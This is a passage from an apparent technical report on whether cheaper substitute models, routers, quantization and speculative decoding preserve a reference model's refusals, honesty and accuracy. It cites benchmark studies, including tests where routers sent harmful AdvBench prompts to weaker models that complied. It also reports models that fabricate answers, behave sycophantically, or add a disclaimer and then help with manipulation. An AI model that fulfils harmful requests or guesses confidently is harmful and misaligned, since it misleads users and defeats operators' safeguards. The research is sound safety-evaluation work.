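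One example is a recommendation system with four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only two attributes and none can fall below zero, an even split between those two gives each about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, so the total drops to about 14.

The proof assumes that security and the optimizer's objective compete for the same resource. Wiping a key competes with speed because it takes time, but a refusal is often short and therefore cheap. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested became more useful as its output limit rose to about 4,000 tokens, but it was most secure with a limit of 120. Tuning a router for cost therefore does not directly favor removing refusals. They are lost only if the model that is cheapest for other reasons happens to refuse less. The conclusion still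 follows from a more defensible premise, that an optimizer does not protect what its objective leaves out.

### How little a rare refusal counts

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the operator tests a substitute on a random sample of 5,000 requests. The probability that the sample contains no harmful request at all is

0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61

A sample of 5,000 requests has a 30% chance of containing exactly one harmful request. If the substitute fulfils that request and the grader counts this as a failure, the substitute's score falls by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody would notice this drop, because random sampling typically moves the average over 5,000 requests by about 0.4 points for a model that is right about 90% of the time. At the same rate, a service that handles a million requests would receive about 100 harmful ones.

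The result also depends on the penalty assigned to each failure. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of 50 cents was too small to outweigh the saving from Haiku when the router could not tell which requests were harmful. With one harmful request in 10,000, even if Haiku fulfilled all of them and Opus none, the operator would have to value each harmful answer at about −$175 before this difference alone justified sending everything to Opus. Many operators might accept that figure, but an objective that counts every failure equally cannot give harmful answers a separate penalty.

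The main weakness of premise 2 is that an operator does not have to test on a random sample. Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 38,869 requests, about half of which test security, in which they include privacy and bias as well as refusal. They then trained a router that predicts usefulness and security separately and estimates which matters more for each request. This router recovered 61% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, but only 50% when they merged the two predictions into one. They explain that a merged model tends to fit the more common usefulness scores and does worse on security.

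This shows that measuring refusals helps, but less so with unfamiliar requests. The component that recognizes security-related requests correctly identified 99.6% of them when they came from the same sources as its training data, but only 74.2% when they came from new sources. The router treated the requests the component missed much like ordinary ones.

### Whether safety follows ability

Although refusals are rare in test sets, the quality score might still protect them if safety tracks general ability. A substitute that matches the reference model on ordinary questions should then also match it on harmful ones, and a drop in safety should show up as a drop in quality.

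*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general ability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for a test of moral knowledge. But it was −67% for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of what a model knows may track ability more closely than benchmarks of how it tends to behave. If so, a quality score would protect accuracy better than it protects refusal or honesty.

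Those models are old, but newer comparisons are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that larger open-weight models broke safety rules somewhat less often (a rank correlation of −0.36 across 46 models), and suggests that model family matters more than size. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but slightly lowered the harm score (higher is safer).

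Three other studies compare larger and smaller models from the same family. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. *SSP-Bench* (2026) counted unsafe answers, and *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored sycophancy.

| Measure | Larger model | Smaller model | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of harmful tasks, higher is safer (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1: 0.60 | GPT-4.1-nano: 0.42 | Larger |
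| Same measure | Llama-3.1-70B: 0.78 | Llama-3.1-8B: 0.89 | Smaller |
| Share of unsafe answers (*SSP-Bench*) | Gemma-3-27B: 14.5% | Gemma-3-1B: 6.2% | Smaller |
| Sycophancy, lower is better (*The Granularity Gap*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1.94 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.71 | Smaller |
| Same measure | Gemini 3.0 Pro: 1.46 | Gemini 3.0 Flash: 1.53 | Larger |

Wang and colleagues' measure gives a good score to a model that refuses a harmful task, but also to a weak model that attempts the task and fails. Such failures may explain part of the result for the smaller Llama. The Gemma result is more informative about refusal. When asked how to manipulate a colleague into taking the blame for a mistake, the smallest Gemma refused, while the largest gave a strong disclaimer and then explained how to do it.

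Premise 3 holds up well as stated, since the models do differ. But a cheaper model may refuse more or less often than the one it replaces, and an operator cannot infer which from price or test scores.

### Separate safety filters

Many services have safeguards besides the answering model's own refusals. They can run a *guard model*, which screens requests or answers for harmful content, alongside whichever model the router picks. Xue and colleagues point out that routing is a natural place for such safeguards. If the guard screens every request and catches everything the reference model would have refused, the argument's conclusion does not hold for refusals, however the substitute behaves.

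That condition is demanding, and guard models also cost money. Xue and colleagues describe SafeRoute, which saves money by using a small guard model for most inputs and a large one only for inputs it classifies as hard. SafeRoute is also a router, but its objective measures safety. A filter for harmful content also does not stop a substitute model from guessing when it lacks an answer.

Linux developers took a similar approach to wiping memory. Xu and colleagues report that the developers replaced an ordinary wipe in the kernel's random-number code with `memzero_explicit`, a function that compilers were not supposed to optimize away. The developers later had to patch that function twice, once because of an optimization in GCC and once for Clang, another widely used compiler.

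In the wiped-key example, the programmer wrote the wipe as a line of code, so it is clear what the compiler should have preserved. An operator who wants a substitute model to preserve the reference model's refusals has no such line, and must first decide which differences between the two models' answers count as a loss.

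## What it means for a substitute to preserve refusal, honesty and accuracy

An operator could require a substitute to produce any given text with the same probability as the reference model, or only to match its test scores. Two other standards fall between these.

| Standard | What it requires of the substitute |
|---|---|
| Identical output distribution | It gives every possible answer to every request with the same probability as the reference model. |
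| Case-by-case refinement | It succeeds on every request on which the reference model succeeds. |
| Bounded violation rate | It fails where the reference model would have succeeded on no more than a set share of requests, such as 1%. |
| Equal averages | It succeeds as often as the reference model overall. |

An identical distribution is a requirement on text. The other standards compare outcomes, so they need a rule that marks each answer as a success or a failure. Given such a rule, let *b* be the share of requests on which the reference model succeeds and the substitute fails, and let *g* be the share on which the substitute succeeds and the reference model fails. Then

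substitute's average − reference model's average = *g* − *b*

Case-by-case refinement requires *b* = 0, so the average cannot fall. A bounded violation rate requires *b* to stay below some limit, and the average can fall by no more than that limit. Equal averages require only that *g* = *b*, and both could be large. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers who want to update models without losing correct answers have used the first two standards, constraining the rate of newly wrong answers to be zero or at most a given constant.

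In compilers, refinement means that the new program does only what the original permits. This definition is too weak for language models if applied literally. A model that picks its words at random usually gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a reference model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 could still give the harmful answer. A substitute that gave that answer every time would therefore pass. To rule this out, the table defines refinement by success.

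Randomness causes another problem. If the reference model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, there is a 9% chance that one run is right and the next is wrong (0.9 × 0.1), so even a perfect copy would sometimes seem to break the rule. One can instead compare each model's probability of success on each request, or turn the randomness off by always picking the most probable token. Small differences can remain even then. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, reruns the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently to measure how many answers change without any compression.

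### An exact match: speculative decoding

One widely used technique meets the strictest standard. A large model normally needs a separate pass through its calculations for each token it writes. In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. For the next token, let *p* be the large model's probabilities and *q* the draft model's. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the rule:

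1. The draft model picks a token *x* with probability *q*(*x*).
2. The system accepts *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).
3. If it rejects *x*, it picks a replacement, giving each token a probability proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*).

After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and starts again from the replacement. Each pass of the large model produces at least one token and at most one more than the draft contains, as *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) explains.

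Suppose someone asks for help forging a prescription, and the reply can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" or "Sure". The large model nearly always refuses, but the draft model often does not.

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability, *p* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Draft model's probability, *q* | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the system accepts the token | 1 | 0.25 |
| Probability of an accepted draft | 0.6 | 0.1 |
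| Probability of a replacement | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "Sure" 40% of the time, and the system accepts a quarter of those proposals. It rejects the rest, 30% of all cases, and always replaces them with "Sorry", because that is the only token more likely under the large model than under the draft model. The resulting probabilities match the large model's exactly.

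*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) proves that this works for any number of tokens. A token comes from an accepted draft with probability min(*p*, *q*) and from a replacement with probability max(0, *p* − *q*), which add up to *p*. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the result from single tokens to whole sequences. The combined system therefore refuses, admits ignorance and makes mistakes exactly as often as the large model, and a bad draft model only makes it slower. This holds without anyone having to define a refusal or list the properties worth keeping.

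This guarantee requires the large model to check every token, so speculative decoding saves time but cannot save money by leaving the large model out, as a router does. The method also needs both models' probabilities over the same set of tokens, which customers who use a model through an API often cannot get.

### What the relaxed versions give up

In the example, the exact rule rejects 30% of drafts. *DIVERSED* (2026) presents a theorem that any rule with fewer rejections must move the output away from the large model's distribution. Many developers accept that trade for more speed. With the same two tokens, common variants give these results:

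| Rule | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|
| Exact | 10% |
| After a rejection, draw the replacement from *p* itself | 13% |
| Lenience: accept with probability min(1, *p*/0.5*q*) | 20% |
| Blending: aim for the midpoint of *p* and *q* | 25% |
| Truncation: accept any token with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's favourite | 40% |

Drawing the replacement from *p* here raises the chance of starting a harmful answer by almost a third. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this practice is widely used.

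Truncation comes closest to the compiler's idea of refinement, since the system outputs only tokens that pass the large model's cutoff. But the probabilities among those tokens come entirely from the draft model. In the example, "Sure" narrowly passes, so the system outputs it as often as the draft model would on its own. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, one truncation method scored lower than the large model with the same cutoff, by 0.38 percentage points on school mathematics problems and 6.67 points on harder competition problems. Earlier comparisons hid this loss because they used the large model without the cutoff, and the cutoff itself improves accuracy.

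Lenience did much better, with accuracy close to the exact rule's. It caps each token's probability at a multiple of the large model's, in this case double. But the cap applies to each token separately, so a ten-token answer could in principle become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the large model. The tests covered mathematics, programming, multilingual questions and the use of software tools, all of which have answers that a program can check. They did not measure how often a relaxed system would fulfil a request that the large model refuses.

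### Flips: what equal averages hide

A *flip* is a case where the reference model and the substitute have different outcomes. Suppose each model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their average accuracy is the same, but the number of flips depends on how many of their mistakes are on the same questions.

| Overlap between the mistakes | Newly wrong | Newly right | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
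| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What chance would produce | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the worst case, the substitute fails on 100 questions that the reference model would have answered correctly. That is a violation rate of 10%, but the score stays the same.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found many flips in compressed models. They mostly studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. (This figure counts flips in both directions.)

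The close balance between gains and losses is surprising. Most answers start out right and a four-option question has three wrong options, so a random disturbance should do more harm than good. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On one test, the average gap for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more easily. After one form of 4-bit quantization, the model changed 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones.

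Version updates have the same effect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 got 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong. That is 29% of the 951 and 9.2% of all 3,000. Because the net drop was so small, Llama 3.1 must also have correctly answered about 260 questions that Llama 3 had got wrong.

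Some of those 277 answers were probably lucky guesses. The old model was right on less than a third of the questions, and the correct answers that were lost were concentrated among those in which it had little confidence. Losses are much smaller on easier material. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, 31 of 1,196 correct answers became wrong. However, these studies compare closely related models. A router's cheaper model may come from a different developer, so an operator has no reason to expect fewer flips from it.

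Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should mimic the original, so developers should measure how much it differs from the original as well as how capable it is. An operator who only wants useful answers may accept a substitute with the same average score, since customers gain as much as they lose. The case for accepting equal averages is weaker for refusal, because correctly answering one more tax question does not make up for explaining how to build a weapon.

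### Refusal

A model can fail at refusal by fulfilling a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. A substitute violates case-by-case refinement in either of these situations:

- The request is harmful, the reference model refuses it and the substitute fulfils it.
- The request is harmless, the reference model answers it and the substitute refuses.

A test of harmful requests alone would give a perfect score to a program that refuses everything. Comparing overall refusal rates is also inadequate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the reference model refuses exactly those. A substitute that refuses 25 of the harmful requests and 25 harmless ones has the same 5% refusal rate but fulfills half of the harmful requests.

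A limit on the violation rate across all requests can fail in a similar way, because harmful requests are too rare to push the total over the limit. The operator needs a separate limit on the violation rate among harmful requests. This limit can differ from the one on unnecessary refusals, because a customer can often rephrase a question that was refused, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions.

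Both situations also require someone to have decided which requests are harmful and what counts as fulfilling them. Those decisions are difficult when a model gives a warning and then helps anyway, as the largest Gemma model did when asked how to shift blame onto a colleague. Refinement is also relative to the reference model, so if that model fulfils a harmful request, the substitute may do so too without violating the standard.

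### Honesty

Whether an answer is honest depends partly on what the model giving it has learned. Suppose a customer asks when a small railway station closed. The reference model has learned the date and correctly answers "1964". A student model distilled from thousands of such replies may have learned to answer this kind of question with a confident year, without having learned this particular year. If it answers "1971", it has copied the reference model's manner but fabricated the date. Answering "1964" by chance would pass an accuracy test, but the student would still have no grounds for the claim.

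The honest reply for the student is "I don't know". This reply is less accurate than the reference model's, which would have given the right date, but it is not less honest. A substitute that knows less than the reference model can therefore be as honest only if it admits ignorance more often. An operator who rewards the substitute for agreeing with the reference model's answers discourages it from admitting ignorance.

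Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model had grounds for an answer, so they use substitutes for that judgement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that evaluates models, uses this ratio:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The ratio covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it estimates how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Lucky guesses count as correct answers and are left out. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a ratio of 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly, which is more than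 half of those it did not get right. An operator who moved factual questions from Argon to Fable would probably get more right answers, but also roughly three times as many wrong ones, or more.

Knowledge and honesty also change separately over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A model also doesn't have to be large to admit ignorance. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

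A substitute can have the same hallucination rate as the reference model and still make more false statements. Suppose both models guess on 60% of the questions they cannot answer correctly, but the reference model can answer 80% of all questions correctly and the substitute only 40%. The reference model then makes false statements on 12% of all questions (0.2 × 0.6) and the substitute on 36% (0.6 × 0.6). To match the reference model's 12%, the substitute would have to guess on only 20% of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

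The result also depends heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later that day 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. Figures so far apart must rest on different questions or definitions, so an operator comparing two models has to take both numbers from the same test.

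One method of making a model more honest satisfies a form of refinement. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a system that screens a model's answers to questions about images. It either passes each answer through unchanged or replaces it with an abstention, so it can never make a claim the original model would not have made. It can still suppress a correct answer. To control this, the researchers set the abstention threshold by measuring how many originally correct answers it suppresses on held-out images.

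### Accuracy

Accuracy is the easiest of the three properties to define, since an answer is right or wrong whichever model gives it. But checking an answer requires knowing the right one, and customers' questions don't come with answer keys the way benchmarks do.

Without an answer key, an operator can treat the reference model's answers as the truth, but then the substitute is marked wrong whenever it corrects one of the reference model's mistakes. If the two models are each right on 900 of 1,000 questions and share no mistakes, they agree on only 800, so the substitute scores 80% even though it is right on 90%. The method also misses shared mistakes. If both models give the same wrong dose for a medicine, the operator counts the substitute's answer as correct. The method is therefore most useful where the reference model is nearly always right.

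Sheng and Lu show that newly wrong answers are harder to spot without an answer key. They tested whether low confidence in the new model's answer could identify these errors. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, a newly wrong answer ranked as more suspicious than an unchanged one 82% to 85% of the time. An operator without a key would have to include all the multiple-choice questions, which lowered the figure to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

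### Which of the compiler's requirements hold

Translation validation works because compilers meet four requirements: the source program has an exact meaning, a program can check the relation between source and output, the validator never accepts a bad output, and there is something safe to use when the validator rejects an output. Speculative decoding meets all four, so it can offer an exact guarantee. Other forms of substitution only partly meet them.

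| Requirement | Speculative decoding | Router, cascade or distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning for the source | The large model's token probabilities | Available only by running the reference model on each request |
| Checkable relation | Equal probabilities | Simple with an answer key; a matter of judgement for refusal and honesty |
| Sound validator | The acceptance rule, which has a proof | No proof; scoring rules and judges make mistakes |
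| Safe return path | A replacement token | Usually the reference model, if it is still in service |

In one sense, the reference model's behavior is exactly defined, because its numerical weights determine the probability of every reply. But an operator can find out what it would do with a request only by running it, which costs the money that the substitute was meant to save. A compiler's validator can cover billions of possible inputs with one formula, but no equivalent exists for everything that a customer might type. An operator can therefore state case-by-case refinement as a standard but cannot prove that a router or a distilled model meets it, although a single counterexample found in testing would show that it does not.

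The lack of a sound validator matters most. If a substitute violates the standard on 5% of requests and a checking program catches four out of five violations, violations still get through on 1% of requests. That may be a good service, but its violation rate is limited, not zero, and the operator has to estimate it from a sample. A language model used as the judge has the same problem, because it can also make mistakes, possibly the same ones.

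The safe return path carries over best, because a cascade can nearly always pass a request to the reference model, which takes the same text as input. By the definition of refinement, the reference model's own answer can never be a violation. But returning to the reference model doesn't help if an agent has already deleted files, and it isn't possible if a company retired its teacher model after distillation.

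Sending requests back to the reference model can also discard good answers. Sheng and Lu tried this with the most suspicious 10% of requests. In one mathematics trial, it corrected 27% of the newly wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points because the reference model was wrong on some questions that the new model had answered correctly. Only one of the three trials they report produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points.

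### Refinement for agent workflows

In 2026 several groups applied compiler methods to the written procedures that AI agents follow. *COVENANT* (2026) turns a procedure into a graph of permitted steps so that an agent cannot depart from it. *AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026) aims to reduce cost by combining steps into fewer requests to the model when the model does not need to see one result before planning the next action. This could weaken a safeguard, much as dead store elimination does, if the model would have stopped after seeing an intermediate result that it is no longer shown.

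Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, define refinement for this setting. Their compiler, ARTIC, takes a procedure in ordinary English, such as a hospital's rules for assigning patients to a care programme, and produces a program that calls a language model for each small step. Each step declares which documents or data it reads and writes. The definition is one-way, as in a conventional compiler:

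for every pair of matching starting states, if the compiled workflow can reach an end state, then the original procedure can reach a matching one

English instructions are often ambiguous, and a compiled workflow does not have to preserve every reading of them. Two states match if their observable contents agree in substance, even if the wording differs. The observables are the final outputs, the visible decisions about which path to take, and any intermediate results that affect these. Temporary files and records of where information came from don't count unless they affect something observable. A hospital that needs those records for an audit would have to declare them as outputs, because otherwise a compiled workflow could drop them and still match the original.

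ARTIC checks a compiled workflow in three ways. First, an ordinary program looks for structural errors, such as a step that reads a document no earlier step has produced. Second, a language model compares small pieces of the workflow with the matching parts of the original. Xu and colleagues prove that if every piece refines its part and the parts fit together correctly, the whole workflow refines the original. Third, the language model works through invented cases with both versions, and the compiler looks for differences. In one example, a made-up referral from an unqualified person revealed that the compiled version checked only that a referral existed, although the original required one from a qualified source.

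The proof about combining pieces is sound, but it starts from a language model's judgements about each piece. The English procedure has no formal meaning, so the definition uses whatever the language model does when it simulates the procedure. If the model misreads both versions in the same way, the check will pass.

The checks seem to help. On a medical task, agents completed 88% of cases with the full system, 80% without the simulated cases, and 72% when Xu and colleagues also removed the piece-by-piece comparison. But the task had only 25 cases, so each drop is just two patients. Task success is also only indirect evidence that the workflow is faithful.

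Compiling the procedures raised Qwen3-235B's average success rate across 11 kinds of work from 60% to 85%, but on warehouse inspection it fell from 80% to 50%. That task had 50 cases, so the compiled workflow must have failed on at least 15 that the model had completed with the original text.

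## What routers trained on preferences do with harmful requests

A router may send a harmful request to a different model when the reference model would have refused it. Whether the service still refuses then depends on that model. Many routers choose models based on records of which answers people, or other models, preferred. RouteLLM is a useful example because its developers published how they built it and other researchers later tested it on harmful prompts.

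### How RouteLLM works

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) started with about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The votes covered dozens of models, and each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of them on average. To get enough examples, the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers, called the top two strong and the third weak, and pooled the contests between strong and weak models. They kept each request and the name of the winner but discarded the answers.

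They then added about 120,000 synthetic comparisons, which cost around $700. For each one, GPT-4 judged whether an existing GPT-4 answer was better than a new answer from Mixtral-8x7B, a much cheaper open-weight model.

From this data, a router learns to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer to a request *q* would win:

send *q* to the strong model if P(strong wins | *q*) ≥ α; otherwise send it to the weak model

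The threshold α depends on the budget. An operator who can afford the strong model for 20% of requests runs the router on a sample of traffic and sets α so that 20% of the sample scores at or above it. This limits spending but not how often the weak model fails. Limiting failures would require setting the threshold from labelled failures.

Ong and colleagues built four routers that estimate the probability in different ways:

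- *Similarity-weighted ranking* uses the past votes directly and gives more weight to those on requests that resemble the new one.
- *Matrix factorization*, a technique from recommendation systems, represents each model and each request as a list of numbers and combines them into a score.
- The *BERT classifier* is a small, older language model that the researchers trained further to predict the winner.
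- The *causal LLM classifier* does the same with a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

On MT-Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the matrix factorization router closed half the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 while sending only 13% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random routing. But on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, routers trained only on human votes did about as well as random routing. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being unlike the training data. Adding about 1,500 multiple-choice questions, less than 2% of the data, clearly improved performance on the multiple-choice test. A router may therefore do little better than guess on a type of request missing from its training data, but a small number of relevant examples can help. None of the three benchmarks was designed to test refusal.

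Training on votes may also teach a router to send harmful requests to the weak model. If both models refuse, a voter may well declare a tie, and the router learns that the weak model is good enough. If only the strong model refuses, a user who wanted the answer may vote for the weak model that supplied it. Ong and colleagues do not report how often either happened, so this is a possible mechanism and not a finding. They also reused their routers, without retraining, for pairs of Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 models, and the routers still did well on MT-Bench. But if a router learned to use the weak model because both models refused, it could send harmful requests to a model that complies once the operator replaces the weak model.

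### Fifty harmful prompts

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three of these routers on a benchmark they call DSC, for "diverse, simple and categorized". They used GPT-4o as the strong model and either Llama-3 8B or Mistral-7B as the weak one. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The Meta router chooses between Llama-3 8B and 70B, and the Anthropic router chooses between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

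The safety test used 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. The comparison tasks were meant to be easy enough for the weak model to answer as well as the strong one. They included 50 one-step arithmetic problems, 50 beginners' programming exercises and 540 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The table shows the share of each set that went to the strong model.

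| Router | Harmful prompts | Simple arithmetic | Simple programming | Easy LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Causal LLM classifier | 48% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% | 70% | 32% | 24% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | 64% | 30% | 7% |

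The open routers used the expensive model for nearly all the tasks that did not need it, but two of them rarely used it for the harmful prompts. How much this matters depends on the models behind the router. GPT-4o refused all the harmful prompts in their plain form, while Mistral-7B fulfilled all of them. With that pair, the matrix factorization router would send 48 of the 50 harmful prompts to Mistral-7B, a violation rate of 96%, compared with about 50% if a coin toss chose the model.

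Using the strong model does not fully prevent harmful responses either. GPT-4o fulfilled 60% of the requests in the more effective of two adversarial conditions. Attackers can also craft input to influence which model a router picks.

The Bedrock figures are harder to interpret because Kassem and colleagues do not report how often the models behind those routers complied. Sending 90% of harmful prompts to Haiku does no damage if Haiku refuses them too. The 69.3% figure is also puzzling, because no whole number of prompts out of 50 gives it.

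Because the sample has only 50 prompts, a standard calculation gives wide ranges for the true rates: roughly 1% to 14% for a result of 2 in 50, and roughly 35% to 61% for 24 in 50. The matrix factorization and BERT routers were clearly worse than chance at sending harmful prompts to GPT-4o, while the causal LLM router was indistinguishable from chance. The prompts came from a single collection and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for routers on sale today. The results do show that a router can do well on standard benchmarks and still send nearly every harmful request to the less safe model.

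### Routing by topic

Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers respond to a request's topic more than to its difficulty. The matrix factorization router sent all of MT-Bench's mathematics questions to the strong model but only 20% of its writing tasks. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions sent to the strong model from 100% to zero, without separating easy questions from hard ones. Such a router probably treats a harmful request in plain prose more like a writing task than a mathematics problem.

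The cause of this pattern is less clear. The researchers looked up the most similar training examples for each harmful prompt. Of the 48 prompts sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data, and the researchers suspect that the preference data taught the router to send them there. But they also write that the training examples resembling harmful prompts are mostly labeled "strong", as are those resembling code and mathematics prompts. Those labels could explain how the router treated easy mathematics, but they should have led it to send the harmful prompts to the strong model.

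Newer commercial routers show a similar pattern on ordinary questions. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Microsoft's and OpenRouter's, in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the chosen model's strength tracked the question's difficulty, no setting scored above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to the same model. None did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and one did 10.5 percentage points worse. The researchers work for a company, Fastino Labs, but report that their own router did not beat random choice on accuracy either.

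They trace much of this behaviour to the usual objective, quality minus weighted cost. In their model, each language model has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and the probability of a correct answer is

σ(*a* − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Suppose the strong model's ability is 2 and the weak model's is 0.

| Difficulty of the question | Strong model is right | Weak model is right | Gain from the strong model |
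|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 1 (moderate) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 5 (very hard) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The strong model improves the score most on moderately hard questions and adds little on easy or nearly impossible ones, so optimizing for score and cost favors using it on the moderately hard ones. It also favors using the strong model where answers are short, because a short answer costs less but counts as much towards the score.

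Difficulty is also hard to predict from the text of a question, while topic is easy to recognize. Wang and colleagues point out that if the mathematics questions in the training data tend to be hard, a router learns to send all mathematics questions to the strong model, even trivial ones. Kassem and colleagues observed similar behavior.

Routing by topic may be a reasonable strategy if only accuracy matters. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) had 14 models answer 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. On 29 questions, the best single model was wrong and another model was right. Assigning one model to each type of task fixed 21 of these, and taking language into account fixed two more. Routing with the resulting assignments gave 262 correct answers for $3.33, while the best single model gave 245 for $7.69. Lee chose the assignments and tested them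 on the same questions, which inflates their measured accuracy, and the questions of each type came from a single source.

Neither study tested refusal of harmful requests, where this strategy is weakest. A question about chemistry, medicine or computer networks can be harmless or dangerous, and a router that recognizes only the subject will treat both the same way. A router with the same objective can avoid this if its score counts harmful answers as failures. As in the earlier example of Haiku and Opus, it can then learn to send harmful requests to a model that refuses them, provided it can recognize them.

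### Making security part of the objective

SCRouter, the router that Zhang and colleagues built, attempts this by predicting usefulness and security separately. It chooses among 144 options, each of which pairs one of 12 open-weight models with one of 12 limits on the length of the answer. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier estimates the probability *w* that the request is security-related.
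2. For each option, the router predicts how likely the answer is to finish within its limit.
3. It uses that prediction to estimate the option's usefulness *U* and security *S*.
4. It combines these into a quality score, *Q* = (1 − *w*) · *U* + *w* · *S*, and picks the option with the highest (1 − μ) · *Q* − μ · cost, where the operator sets μ between 0 and 1.

Suppose model A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 for security, and model B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the classifier recognizes a harmful request and gives it a security weight *w* of 0.95, A's quality is 0.33 and B's is 0.88, so the router picks B unless it costs far more. If the classifier doesn't recognize the harm and gives the request a *w* of 0.2, A's quality is 0.78 and B's is 0.58, so the router sends the request to A, the less secure model.

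Of the 12 models, Foundation-Sec-8B, which is specialized for cybersecurity, ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for security but fourth for usefulness.

Zhang and colleagues ran all 144 options on their test set, SCRouterBench, and compared SCRouter with existing routers. The table shows how much of the performance gap between random and perfect choice each router closed. A negative figure means the router did worse than random.

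| Router | Usefulness, familiar sources | Security, familiar sources | Usefulness, new sources | Security, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter (largest version) | 52.9% | 72.0% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| R2-Router | 49.4% | 39.1% | 32.5% | 0.3% |
| RADAR (linear version) | 44.9% | 27.4% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| MIRT | 32.4% | 17.6% | 25.8% | −15.4% |

SCRouter and R2-Router choose among the same 144 options. On familiar sources, SCRouter's advantage comes almost entirely from security. On new sources, it leads by a wide margin on usefulness and a much wider one on security. R2-Router kept much of its performance on ordinary questions from new sources but fell to chance on security, a failure that an operator measuring only usefulness would have missed.

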